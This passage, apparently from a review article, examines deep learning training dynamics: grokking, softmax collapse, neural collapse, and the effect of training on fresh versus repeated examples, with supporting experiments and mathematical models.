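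The second descent isn't always worth waiting for. In some runs with 10% noise, the final error was lower than the first minimum, but in many settings a researcher could stop at the first minimum and never see the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and similar precautions may be why scaling studies of language models generally find no double descent as models grow.

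### When the loss gets too small to compute

When the loss is close to zero, the limited precision of computer arithmetic becomes a problem. In the three-class example, the loss keeps falling only if the scores keep growing. At $\lambda = 12$, each wrong class's score is 18 below the right one's. Its term in the softmax total is $e^{-18}$, or about 0.000000015, while the term for the right class is 1. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so it rounds the total to exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient that would raise the right class's score.

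Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse (it is unrelated to neural collapse). They traced it to weight updates made after a network gets every training example right. At that point, in many networks, multiplying all the weights by a number above 1 multiplies the scores too, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. The updates pointed largely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers, so they mostly made the network more confident in answers it already had.

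They tested the consequences on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. A small network trained on 40% of the sums fit them but stayed at chance on the rest. With larger training sets, it began to generalize, then stopped as rounding errors spread through the training examples. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic delayed the stop, and 16-bit arithmetic made it happen sooner. Generalization stopped similarly when the researchers set the right-class signal to zero, so rounding was a cause of the stop.

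Two changes removed the problem. The first replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive scores, so the terms stay close enough in size to add correctly. Networks then grokked without weight decay, even when trained on 40% of the sums, while their weights grew substantially. The second removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights. Networks trained this way generalized with no delay, in one case reaching full test accuracy within 400 steps.

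These results offer an alternative to Nanda and colleagues' explanation of weight decay. Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay works mainly by opposing the useless growth, which keeps the arithmetic accurate and allows updates that change the answers. Their networks generalized while the weights were growing, so shrinking weights can't be essential to grokking. The growth also depends on the loss function. With squared error, which penalizes a score for overshooting its target, larger scores soon stop reducing the loss.

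### Generalization that is lost again

A network that has grokked may later lose its ability to generalize. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They named this "anti-grokking". Each batch held 200 digits, so the network had trained on each digit about 200,000 times by the peak and 2 million times by the end.

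A follow-up paper, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), found a similar decline in a transformer trained on modular addition. The transformer's average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, and the MNIST network's 50% is five times the chance rate for ten digits. Both declines are smaller than the abstract suggests, since it describes test accuracy as falling "back to chance" in both cases. A small amount of weight decay largely prevented the decline in the MNIST network.

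Prakash and Martin link the decline to a few extremely large weights, and found patterns in the first layer that looked like individual digits. They interpret this as a new form of overfitting. Another possibility is that the optimizer, the rule that turns the slope of the loss (the gradient) into weight changes, stops working properly. Evidence for this comes from a very similar experiment in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026), which used 1,000 MNIST digits, squared-error loss, batches of 200 and 10 million steps. With the optimizer Adam at its default settings, the loss became unstable, many units became permanently inactive, and accuracy fell.

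Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size plus a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$. If the gradients settle at around $10^{-6}$, the result is about 0.99, so the weights still move by nearly a full step when there is almost nothing left to correct. Raising the constant to $10^{-4}$ cuts the step to about 1% of that. When van den Beemt and colleagues made this change, or used a variant of Adam that keeps track of the largest past gradients, the loss stayed stable. They did not test Prakash and Martin's network, which started from much larger weights. But that network was trained with a close relative of Adam that has the same default constant, and its squared-error loss and 64-bit arithmetic also make softmax rounding an unlikely cause. Until someone repeats the experiment with a stable optimizer, the decline is better evidence of how Adam behaves at near-zero loss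 than of what networks eventually learn.

Van den Beemt and colleagues mainly challenged a different late effect. Humayun and colleagues had reported in 2024 that, long after networks fit the training set, they suddenly become robust to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture designed to fool the network. Their attack uses gradients to find these changes, but rounding in the softmax can erase the gradients, so the attack fails even though the network is still easy to fool. A stronger attack removed much of the apparent robustness in the MNIST networks and nearly all of it in larger networks on CIFAR-10. Papyan and colleagues also reported better robustness in the terminal phase, but they used one attack and 100 test pictures for each network, and their result needs the same check.

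### Whether collapse causes generalization

Neural collapse often accompanies good test accuracy, so some researchers treat it as a cause of generalization. The two are hard to separate in ordinary training because they develop together. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used grokking to separate them in time. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps, with half the examples held out, and tracked how tightly the features clustered by class. Clustering began while the network was still memorizing and tightened sharply when the network generalized.

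They also tracked flatness, or how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly. Their measure multiplies the curvature of the loss by the size of the last layer's weights, so rescaling a unit doesn't change the result. The solution stayed sharp while the network was memorizing and became flat only around the time the network generalized.

Timing can't establish a cause, so Han and colleagues intervened by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded loose clusters. The clusters spread out through most of training, and test accuracy was unaffected. Collapse is therefore not necessary for generalization, at least in this network. It isn't sufficient either, since a network could collapse its training images perfectly and still send new ones to the wrong cluster. The ResNet-18 had no delay between fitting and generalizing, so the experiment doesn't show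 what would happen if collapse were suppressed during grokking.

Penalizing flatness did lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed around 60% with the penalty, compared with about 78% at best, and it recovered after Han and colleagues removed the penalty at epoch 200. An image transformer's accuracy on a 100-class part of ImageNet dropped from about 43% to 38%. They conclude that flatness is "potentially necessary", which is more cautious than the paper's title.

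That caution is justified because the penalty may have hurt accuracy by interfering with learning in general. It works only while the network is unsure of its answers, which conflicts with the main loss. The flatness measure also depends on confidence. Han and colleagues prove that a collapsed network becomes flatter as its scores grow, with the measure shrinking roughly like $\lambda^2 e^{-a\lambda}$ for a positive constant $a$. Part of such a network's flatness therefore comes from the same growth that leads to rounding errors. They also note that encouraging flatness does little to improve accuracy, so the case for flatness as a cause is weaker than the case against collapse.

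### What each effect requires

| Effect | Conditions in the experiments | Exposures of each example |
|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | Nearly every example fitted, one label per input | 300 to 350 |
| Epoch-wise double descent | Wrong labels that never change, and a network large enough to fit them | Up to 4,000 |
| Learning stopped by rounding | Every example fitted, softmax loss, no weight decay | One per step |
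| Late loss of accuracy | Every example fitted, Adam or a close relative, no weight decay | About 2 million in the MNIST runs |

A network can fit a wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, as long as the label never changes. Contradictory labels limit the growth of the scores. If a picture has three "cat" labels and one "dog" label, the loss is lowest when the score for "cat" is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, higher than the score for "dog", and a larger gap raises the loss. Many words can follow the same opening, so text is full of such cases, which complicates any search for neural collapse in language models.

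All of these experiments kept training on the same examples after the network had fitted them. Repetition is most clearly necessary for epoch-wise double descent, because the network has to see the same picture with the same wrong label often enough to learn it. Neural collapse and growing scores may depend less on repetition. If a task is easy enough that the network also gets new examples right, training on fresh examples would reward higher confidence and tighter clusters too.

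## The same task with fresh or repeated examples

Researchers can compare fresh and repeated data fairly by training two copies of a network on the same task for the same number of steps, one on fresh examples and the other on repeated ones. This works best for tasks such as arithmetic, where a program can generate as many examples as needed.

Nanda and colleagues made this comparison with small transformers on three tasks:

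- In five-digit addition, the network adds two random five-digit numbers and gives the sum digit by digit.
- In the repeated-subsequence task, part of a random sequence of symbols appears twice, and the network predicts the second appearance.
- In the skip-trigram task, the network reads a list of numbers from 0 to 19 in which exactly one is 10 or more, and has to output that one.

With fresh examples, the networks did not grok on any of the tasks. There are 10 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so the addition network almost never saw the same sum twice, and its training and test loss matched. It did grok when trained on only 700 sums, as did the networks for the other two tasks with 512 examples each.

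This result follows partly from the definition of grokking, since a network that never sees an example twice has no training set to fit first. The runs on small datasets are more informative because they show that scarce data can produce the delay outside modular arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues describe restricting the data as "necessary and sufficient" for grokking on two of the tasks, but they report only one small dataset for each. In their modular addition runs, a closed dataset with 60% of the table produced no delay, so the dataset has to be small as well as closed.

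### Delayed learning without repetition

The loss curves on fresh data had sudden drops. In five-digit addition, each of the six digits in the answer had its own. One began around step 150 and another came around step 270, though the second didn't show in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of the first. The repeated-subsequence network had one sharp drop, when it formed induction heads, which are attention patterns that find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what came after it. Training and test loss dropped together each time.

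A network can therefore make little progress for a long time and then improve suddenly, even when no example is repeated. This is called delayed learning, and performance on training and held-out examples improves late in both cases. In delayed generalization, performance improves early on the training examples and only later on held-out ones. A plot of held-out accuracy alone can look the same for delayed learning and delayed generalization.

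In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied delayed learning on fresh data. Their main task gives a one-layer transformer 16 random numbers between 1 and 16. The network has to copy the first number, then add each neighbouring pair and give the remainder after division by 17. They trained it without weight decay, using a new batch of 256 sequences at every step, out of about 18 quintillion possible sequences.

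The loss plateaued and then fell abruptly. During the plateau, the network copied the first number correctly but got most of the sums wrong, often giving the same number several times in a row. Its internal representations of different output positions were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely moved, but the network's attention gradually shifted towards the numbers it needed to add.

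To test whether attention was the bottleneck, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start of training, and the network learned faster. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. When they fixed the attention and embedding weights at the values from a finished run, the other layers learned with no significant plateau. Fixing the later processing layers in the same way didn't help.

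This resembles circuit formation in grokking. But the network has nothing to memorize here, so hidden progress can precede a sudden improvement without memorization. Gopalani and Hu also found nearly parallel representations early in the pretraining of real language models. In OLMo-2 7B, the average similarity between representations fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 by step 600.

A simple model explains why such plateaus end suddenly. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, gave a small attention model a sequence of $T$ random vectors, each with $d$ entries. The answer depends only on the last vector, so the model has to learn both where to look and what to do with what it finds. Write $w$ for its progress on the calculation and $a$ for the extra attention score it gives the last vector. Both start at zero, and early in training

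$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+a}{T\sqrt d}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{w}{T\sqrt d}.$$

Learning the attention and learning the calculation speed each other up. With $\tau = t/(T\sqrt d)$, the solution is $w = \sinh\tau$ and $a = \cosh\tau - 1$. Both quantities are small at first and later grow exponentially. The time scale is $T\sqrt d$, so doubling the sequence length roughly doubles the length of the plateau. The equations use averages over an unlimited supply of examples, so they involve no finite training set.

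### Image classifiers with a hundred times more pictures

Arithmetic has exact rules, so results from it may not carry over to messier data. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) made the same kind of comparison with image classifiers. They needed far more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, so they used a generative model to make 6 million similar ones and another network to label them. In the main experiments, they trained one copy of each classifier on 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs and another copy on 5 million images for one epoch.

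The usual way to break down test error is to add the training error and the generalization gap. This isn't much help once training error reaches zero, because the gap is then just the test error under another name. Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a different split. If $f_t$ is the network after $t$ steps on repeated data and $g_t$ is its copy after $t$ steps on fresh data, then

$$\mathrm{TestError}(f_t) = \mathrm{TestError}(g_t) + \varepsilon_t.$$

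The first term measures how quickly the network learns with unlimited data. The remainder $\varepsilon_t$, called the bootstrap error, is the added error from reusing examples. In the main results, error is one minus the probability the network gives to the correct class, averaged over test pictures.

Across 500 randomly chosen network designs, with between 70,000 and 5.5 million parameters, the two copies often finished within 3 percentage points of each other, even though one had seen 100 times as many distinct pictures. Differences between designs also appeared in both settings. A convolutional network generalized much better from 50,000 pictures than a fully connected network that could represent all the same functions, and its faster learning from fresh pictures accounts for nearly all of that advantage.

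A second experiment used real photographs, and the task was to tell hunting dogs from birds. One copy trained on 10,000 photographs for 120 epochs. There weren't enough photographs to train the other copy for as long in a single pass, so it went over 155,000 of them nearly eight times.

Two features of these experiments limit what they show about heavy repetition. First, the training program randomly cropped and mirrored each picture, so the 100 exposures were to slightly different versions. The remainder was larger without this data augmentation, and also with small datasets. Second, Nakkiran and colleagues ended each comparison once the copy trained on repeated data had less than 1% training error. They argue that beyond that point this copy has almost stopped changing while the other keeps improving. But grokking, neural collapse and the second descent all take place largely after a network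 has fitted its training set, so the small remainder is weak evidence about them. Nakkiran and colleagues themselves list epoch-wise double descent as a case where the remainder can be large.

The difference between training on fresh and repeated examples can be large in simple models as well. In linear regression with 1,000 inputs, fresh data gave a much better result than repeating 20 training examples. With 100 examples and a target that no linear model could match exactly, the two results stayed close even as the generalization gap grew.

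The experiments also show that, on this task, the continued growth of a network's scores, and so of its confidence, depended on reusing examples. The two copies of a ResNet-18 had similar error rates, but their test losses diverged drastically. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which keep growing when the network trains on repeated pictures but generally don't when the pictures are fresh.

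### When repeated examples work better than fresh ones

Charton and Kempe found that repeated data worked better than fresh data on three mathematical tasks, whereas in the results so far fresh data was at least as good. They fixed the total number of training examples, counting repeats, and varied how many were distinct.

One task was to multiply two whole numbers between 1 and 1 million and give the remainder after division by 67. There are a trillion possible pairs, so a program that generates new pairs for every batch very rarely repeats one. The models had 35 million parameters and trained on 600 million examples in total.

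| Distinct examples | Average exposures of each | Models above 50% accuracy | Models reaching 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 or 10 million | 600, 120 or 60 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 25 million | 24 | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 600 million (fresh) | 1 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The models trained on fresh data always answered 0, which is right about 3% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because if fresh data worked as often as 50 million repeated examples, 30 failures in a row would happen only about once in 20,000 attempts. Even after extending training to 2 billion examples, the fresh-data models had learned nothing, while 5 of 19 models trained on 100 million distinct examples had reached 99% accuracy.

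A second task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Charton and Kempe counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 a model could predict correctly. After about a billion examples, models trained on fresh data got 27 right on average, compared with 62 for models that saw 25 million examples 42 times each. The best dataset size depended on how long training lasted. After 30 million examples, models trained on datasets of 1 and 5 million got 20 right, compared with 13 for those trained on larger datasets. But the models trained on 1 million examples soon overfitted and stopped improving at 21.

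The third task, finding the eigenvalues of a 10 × 10 matrix, gives weaker evidence. None of the five models trained on fresh data learned it, while 4 of the 30 trained on repeated examples reached 99% accuracy. If fresh data had the same success rate, all five runs would still fail about half the time. Earlier work by Charton also found that models this shallow could not learn the task from fresh data, which makes the result more credible.

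A model seems to learn the task only if it does so before it starts to overfit. Charton and Kempe trained ten models on 200,000 examples of a smaller eigenvalue problem, with 5 × 5 matrices. The test loss levelled off after the models had seen each example about ten times. Four models then learned the task and overfit later. The other six began to overfit first and never learned it.

This differs from grokking. Charton and Kempe saw no long delay between fitting the training set and generalizing, and their datasets held millions of examples instead of hundreds or thousands. Repetition helped these models get off the plateau, which shortened the delay before they learned the task.

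### Two-set training

A small dataset speeds up learning but leads to overfitting, and a large one does the reverse. Charton and Kempe combined the two and called this two-set training. They choose a small set of $S$ examples at random and draw each training example from it with probability $p$. The remaining examples come from a much larger set or are new. Over $T$ examples in total, the model sees each example in the small set about $pT/S$ times.

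For greatest common divisors, $S = 50{,}000$ and $p = 0.25$ worked well. Over 600 million training examples, each member of the small set appeared about 3,000 times, and the other 450 million examples were new. These models got 67 divisors right on average, compared with 25 for models trained only on fresh data. On multiplication modulo 67, 15 of 26 models reached 99% accuracy when trained on a mix of fresh examples and 2.5 million examples repeated 60 times each, while no model trained only on fresh data did.

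The choice of examples for the small set made little difference. Charton and Kempe tried easy examples, rare ones and ones with small numbers, and saw at best a slight improvement over a random choice. They also tried replacing the small set during training. With 250,000 examples at a time, replacing the set after 25 exposures worked about as well as replacing it after 100, so thousands of exposures weren't necessary.

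But each batch had to mix repeated examples with others. When each batch came entirely from one set, models never got more than 15 divisors right, and none learned multiplication. Each example in the small set appeared once in every 200,000 examples on average, and Charton and Kempe could not explain how such rare repeats had so large an effect.

### How a small sample can speed up training

In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for small datasets on several tasks, including modular addition and sparse parity, and offered an explanation. In sparse parity, the network receives a row of bits and must determine whether the number of ones in a few secret positions is odd or even.

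Their most useful test removes the difference in exposures. With 20 bits and six secret positions, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. They trained one network on all of them and another on a random sample of 16,384. Each network trained on its whole set at every step, so every example got one exposure per step. The network with the smaller set still converged sooner, in 1,500 steps against more than 2,000. Each of its steps also used 64 times fewer examples, so it needed about a hundred times less computation in total.

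Fresh batches give noisier updates than repeated ones, but that can't explain this result because neither network in this test had any batch noise. Existing proofs that reusing a batch can help don't explain it either, because both networks reused their data equally.

Liu and colleagues argue that a small sample helps by making the layers grow at better relative speeds. They work this out for a simple case with $d$ bits and two secret positions, where the answer $y$ is the product of those two bits, each written as 1 or −1. The network computes

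$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,(w \cdot x)^2 - 1,$$

where the vector $w$ has length 1 and has to pick out the secret positions, and the number $a$ is the output weight. The update to $w$ is proportional to $a$, which starts close to zero, so $w$ hardly moves until $a$ has grown. The speed at which $a$ grows is proportional to the average of $y(w \cdot x)^2$ over the training set.

Over all possible inputs, this average is $2w_1w_2$, where 1 and 2 are the secret positions. For a random starting $w$, its size is about $1/d$. In a sample of $N$ examples, chance adds a term of about $1/\sqrt N$, because each example contributes a number of size about 1 with a nearly random sign. With 100 bits and 400 examples, the chance term is about 0.05 and the true one about 0.01, so the output weight grows roughly five times faster on the sample, and $w$ can then start learning. Liu and colleagues prove that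 if training starts on a sample of between $d$ and $d^2$ examples and then switches to all inputs, the number of steps grows roughly as $(Nd)^{1/4}$, so smaller samples need fewer steps.

The chance term doesn't depend on the task, so a small dataset with random labels should help too. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a network on a small set with random labels and then switching to a large set with correct ones. It learned significantly faster than a network trained on the large set throughout. The initial speedup depended on the size of the small set, not on whether its labels were correct.

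They also adjusted the layers directly. On parity, making the first layer's starting weights smaller and the others larger could eliminate the small set's advantage. A higher learning rate for the first layer greatly reduced it. In transformers, training on fresh data improved most when the weights that determine attention started at eight times their usual size. But finding the right settings took a long search, and the small datasets worked well across a much wider range of settings.

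Zucchet and colleagues found a similar effect in their attention model. They put the same vector in the last position in a fraction $p$ of the sequences, which shortened the plateau by a factor of about $\sqrt{p^2d + (1-p)^2}$, or about four with 64 entries per vector and $p = 0.5$. The model quickly learns what to do with the repeated vector, which draws its attention to the correct position and helps it learn the rest. The benefit held on test data without the repeated vector, but it was temporary, since learning was slower in the long run.

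Small samples may help in more than one way. So and colleagues traced the advantage in Rule 90 to accidental links between single inputs and the answer. Liu and colleagues removed such links from their parity datasets, and the advantage remained. Neither explanation accounts for all of Charton and Kempe's findings. Liu and colleagues got a speedup by training on a small set alone before moving to a larger one, so it isn't clear why two-set training needs mixed batches. They also didn't test greatest common divisors or multiplication modulo 67. Charton and Kempe found that the advantage on divisors persisted with four optimizer settings, but none of those settings changed the relative scale of the layers.

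### Fewer examples or more exposures

If the total number of examples used in training is fixed, replacing fresh examples with repeated ones reduces the number of distinct examples and increases how often the model sees each one. Halving the number of distinct examples, for instance, doubles the exposures to each. A difference between the fresh and repeated runs could come from either change.

The full-batch parity runs suggest that the number of distinct examples made the difference, since exposures per step were equal. Two-set training comes closer to isolating the effect of repetition. In the divisor runs with unlimited data, a repeated set of only 50,000 pairs replaced a quarter of the fresh examples, leaving 450 million distinct ones, and the score still rose from 25 to 67. But repeating so few pairs also gave the accidental patterns in that small sample much more influence on training.

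Success within a fixed training budget also depends on how fast a model learns. The fresh-data models that failed at multiplication might have learned it with more training, or with different settings for each layer. Liu and colleagues closed similar gaps without changing the data, which makes the second possibility plausible. The failures are therefore good evidence that repetition can make a task easier to learn under standard settings, but weak evidence that models can't learn it from fresh data.

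It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Charton and Kempe believe that copied passages in web text may already be helping models during pretraining. Liu and colleagues don't expect to see the advantage directly in much real text, because web data already contains many near-duplicates and free-form writing lacks a clear structure. They think it is more likely to appear in structured tasks such as formal reasoning. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes that researchers had produced grokking outside algorithmic data only by starting networks with weights much larger than usual.

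## What mathematical models say about reusing data

In experiments, reusing a small dataset delays generalization on some tasks and speeds up learning on others. Both effects also appear in mathematical models that are far simpler than a transformer and can be worked out on paper. Each result depends on assumptions about the data, but the models show exactly which quantity changes slowly and why.

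### A delay in linear regression

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both starting at 1, and the right answer is always 0, so both weights should be 0. The training set is a single example with inputs 1 and 0. The model predicts $w_1$ for this example, so training moves $w_1$ towards 0 but leaves $w_2$ at 1. Once $w_1$ is near 0, the model fits its training set but is still wrong about new examples whose second input isn't 0.

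Only weight decay can shrink $w_2$. If the loss is half the squared error, the step size is $\eta$ and the weight decay is $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the two weights by fixed factors:

$$w_1 \to (1-\eta-\eta\lambda)\,w_1, \qquad w_2 \to (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_2.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, $w_1$ loses about 10% per step and falls to a hundredth of its starting value in 44 steps. The other weight loses 0.01% per step and takes about 46,000 steps to fall as far. For most of that time, the training loss is close to zero and the held-out loss is high.

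The same thing happens with $n$ examples and a larger number of weights, $m$. The examples cover at most $n$ directions in weight space, so at least $m-n$ directions get no gradient. Along a covered direction with curvature $h$, which measures how steeply the loss rises, the distance from the final value is multiplied by $1-\eta h-\eta\lambda$ at each step. Along the other directions, the starting value fades more slowly, because it is multiplied by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. The delay is therefore inversely proportional to $\eta\lambda$, as in Kim's rule for grokking.

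Repeating the same examples can't help, because an example whose second input is 0 contains no information about $w_2$. Fresh examples can help if the inputs vary in every direction, because they will eventually provide information about every weight. On average, the error in each direction is then multiplied by $1-\eta\kappa-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\kappa$ is the direction's curvature averaged over all possible examples, so no direction relies on weight decay alone. Learning can still be slow where $\kappa$ is small, but this would be visible in the loss on incoming batches.

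A closed dataset with enough distinct examples also covers every direction. In this model, the delay comes from having too few of them, and repetition lets training continue without adding more.

### The ridge-regression theorem

Linear regression with weight decay is called ridge regression. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it can fit its training set early, generalize badly for as long as one likes, and then generalize well. The theorem covers gradient descent on the whole training set at every step, under these assumptions:

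- The right answers are an exact linear function of the model's input features, with true weights $\theta^*$ and no noise.
- The features of any example have length at most $b$, and the step size is below $1/(\lambda+b^2)$.
- The starting weights $\theta_0$ are random, with variance $\nu^2$.
- The number of examples $n$ is at least of order $b^4\lVert\theta^*\rVert^4\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the target loss and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure.
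- The number of weights $m$ exceeds $n$ by enough for the random starting weights to cause large errors on new examples.
- Weight decay is small compared with $\epsilon/\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$ and $b\sqrt{\epsilon}/\lVert\theta^*\rVert$.

Let $t_1$ be the last step at which training loss is at least $\epsilon$, and $t_2$ the first step at which held-out loss is at most some higher level $c$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

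$$t_1 \le \frac{1}{2\eta h}\ln\frac{6b^2\lVert\theta_0\rVert^2}{\epsilon}, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{(m-n)\nu^2}{2\left(\sqrt{c/\kappa}+\lVert\theta^*\rVert\right)^2},$$

where $h$ is now the smallest curvature along any covered direction and $\kappa$ is the smallest average curvature over all possible examples. Held-out loss eventually falls below $\epsilon$ and stays there. Only the second bound depends on $\lambda$, so reducing the weight decay lengthens the delay without limit.

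Xu and colleagues also give tighter bounds for normally distributed inputs. With 100 examples, 1,000 weights, a step size of 1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and both loss thresholds at 0.01, these bounds imply that the model finishes fitting the training data by about step 1,500 and generalizes no earlier than about step 12,000. Cutting the weight decay to a tenth of that value would raise the second figure to 120,000 and leave the first unchanged.

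Together, the fourth and fifth assumptions require a dataset large enough for a solution with small weights to generalize, but too small to cover every direction. Nanda and colleagues found a similar intermediate range of dataset sizes in modular addition.

But the delay in this model is only the time weight decay takes to remove the effect of the random starting weights. If the weights started at zero, the model would reach nearly the same solution without weight decay and without the delay. Nanda and colleagues' network, by contrast, built a new circuit while its accuracy stayed flat, and the theorem doesn't describe anything like this. The model's held-out loss also falls smoothly. Xu and colleagues saw a flat stretch followed by a rise when they counted the share of answers within a fixed error, so part of the suddenness comes from measuring accuracy instead of loss. The proof doesn't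 extend to noisy answers, where very small weight decay might prevent generalization altogether.

### Late generalization without weight decay

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* gives a model in which the slow quantity is a useful feature that starts out weak. The task is to distinguish two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. One input, the core feature, equals $sy$, where $s$ is a small number, so it always indicates the class, but only weakly. The other $d$ inputs are random numbers unrelated to the class.

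In a sample of $n$ examples, some of these irrelevant inputs match the labels by accident, and the model quickly uses them to fit the training set. The weight on the core feature is a product of two numbers, $uv$, so it grows slowly while both are small. Write $\theta = suv$ for the core feature's contribution, which should reach 1. Once the other weights have settled, and without weight decay,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \approx 2s\left(1-\frac{d}{n}\right)\theta(1-\theta),$$

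where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. The factor $1-d/n$ is roughly the share of the labels that accidental matches can't account for. With 400 examples, 360 irrelevant inputs and $s = 0.01$, the model reaches 95% held-out accuracy when $\theta$ is about 0.83. If $\theta$ starts at 0.001, this takes about 4,250 units of time.

Here the model generalizes only if there are fewer irrelevant inputs than examples. If there were more, the model could use them to fit every label, which would leave no error to push $\theta$ upwards, and accuracy would stay near chance. The ridge-regression theorem instead requires more weights than examples, so the two results describe different causes of a similar curve. Weight decay also has opposite effects in the two results. In the example above, a setting of 0.001 is enough to cancel the growth of $\theta$, and the model never generalizes.

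With fresh examples, the accidental matches average out and the weights on the irrelevant inputs shrink towards zero. Even a small $\theta$ then gives the right class. The loss would still fall slowly, but accuracy on new examples would no longer be delayed until the core feature grows.

*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) showed that a plain linear classifier can also generalize late without weight decay. The cause is the bias, a constant the classifier adds to every score. Once the classifier gets most training examples right by a wide margin, nearly all of the gradient comes from the few examples closest to the boundary. If these are unevenly split between the classes, they push the bias away from its correct value, which is zero in this model.

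The bias then settles at a constant while the other weights grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the bias's relative influence fades extremely slowly. Halving it requires training until the step count is roughly the square of its current value, for instance a million steps instead of a thousand. The proof assumes that a boundary through the origin separates the classes with a gap. It also assumes a fixed dataset, because the accidental imbalance of a few examples dominates only if those examples keep repeating.

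### What a second look at an example adds

Other proofs show that reusing data can help on a task with one hidden direction, a vector $w^*$ of length 1. Each input $z$ is a list of $d$ independent numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, and the answer $y$ depends only on $x = w^* \cdot z$, the input's position along $w^*$. The network has to find $w^*$, but its random starting weights are almost perpendicular to it.

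Take $y = x^3-3x$ as the target. In the first training step, the average push towards $w^*$ is proportional to the average of $yx$, which is

$$\mathrm{E}[x^4]-3\,\mathrm{E}[x^2] = 3-3 = 0.$$

The information exponent measures how well hidden a target's direction is in this way. It is the order of the first Hermite polynomial ($x$, then $x^2-1$, then $x^3-3x$, and so on) whose product with the answer has a non-zero average. For this target, the first two averages are zero and the third is $\mathrm{E}[y^2] = 6$, so the exponent is 3.

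When the exponent $k$ is above 2, ordinary single-pass training on one example at a time needs on the order of $d^{k-1}$ examples to find the direction. This target has $k = 3$, so it needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, or about a million for $d = 1{,}000$, ignoring constants. With an exponent of 1, it would need on the order of $d$. Smoothing the loss lowers the requirement to about $d^{k/2}$, which is still more than $d$ for this target.

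Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that two steps on the same batch can be enough, with a batch size proportional to $d$. Suppose a unit in the network computes $\sigma(h)$, where $h$ is the product of its weights and the input. The first step adds a small copy of every input in the batch to the weights, scaled by that input's answer $y$. The weights still have no component along $w^*$. But when the second step reuses an example, its input overlaps strongly with its own copy in the weights, which shifts $h$ by an amount that depends on $y$.

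The second update is proportional to $y\,\sigma'(h)$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$. Since $h$ now depends on $y$ and $\sigma$ is curved, the update contains higher powers of the answer, including $y^3$. The average of $y^3x$ isn't zero:

$$\mathrm{E}[(x^3-3x)^3x] = 945-945+405-81 = 324.$$

The second step therefore pushes the weights towards $w^*$. Dandi and colleagues call this hidden progress. With a fresh batch, the stored copies belong to other examples, so the shift in $h$ is unrelated to the new answers and the average push remains zero. In simulations with 5,000 dimensions and 15,000 examples, the network that reused its batch found part of the direction in two steps, while the network with fresh batches found none of it.

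The method fails for even targets, such as the fourth Hermite polynomial. These targets have the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so the average of $y^k x$ is zero for every power $k$. As a result, no fixed number of steps on a batch of this size can find the direction.

Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, avoided this by using each example twice in a row. Their algorithm takes a trial step, recomputes the gradient on the same example, uses this second gradient for the real update and then discards the example. Given a suitable activation function and starting point, it finds the direction of any polynomial target with about $d$ examples, or about $d\log^2 d$ if the target is even. Ordinary single-pass training needs about $d^3$ for the fourth Hermite polynomial. Two uses of each example are therefore enough to get the benefit, without thousands of exposures.

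However, the second use immediately follows the first. Arnaboldi and colleagues expect the same effect across epochs, when the network trains on many other examples in between, but their proof doesn't cover that case. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds that, over longer training, full-batch training needs fewer examples than one-pass training in phase retrieval, a task in which the answer doesn't depend on the sign of $x$.

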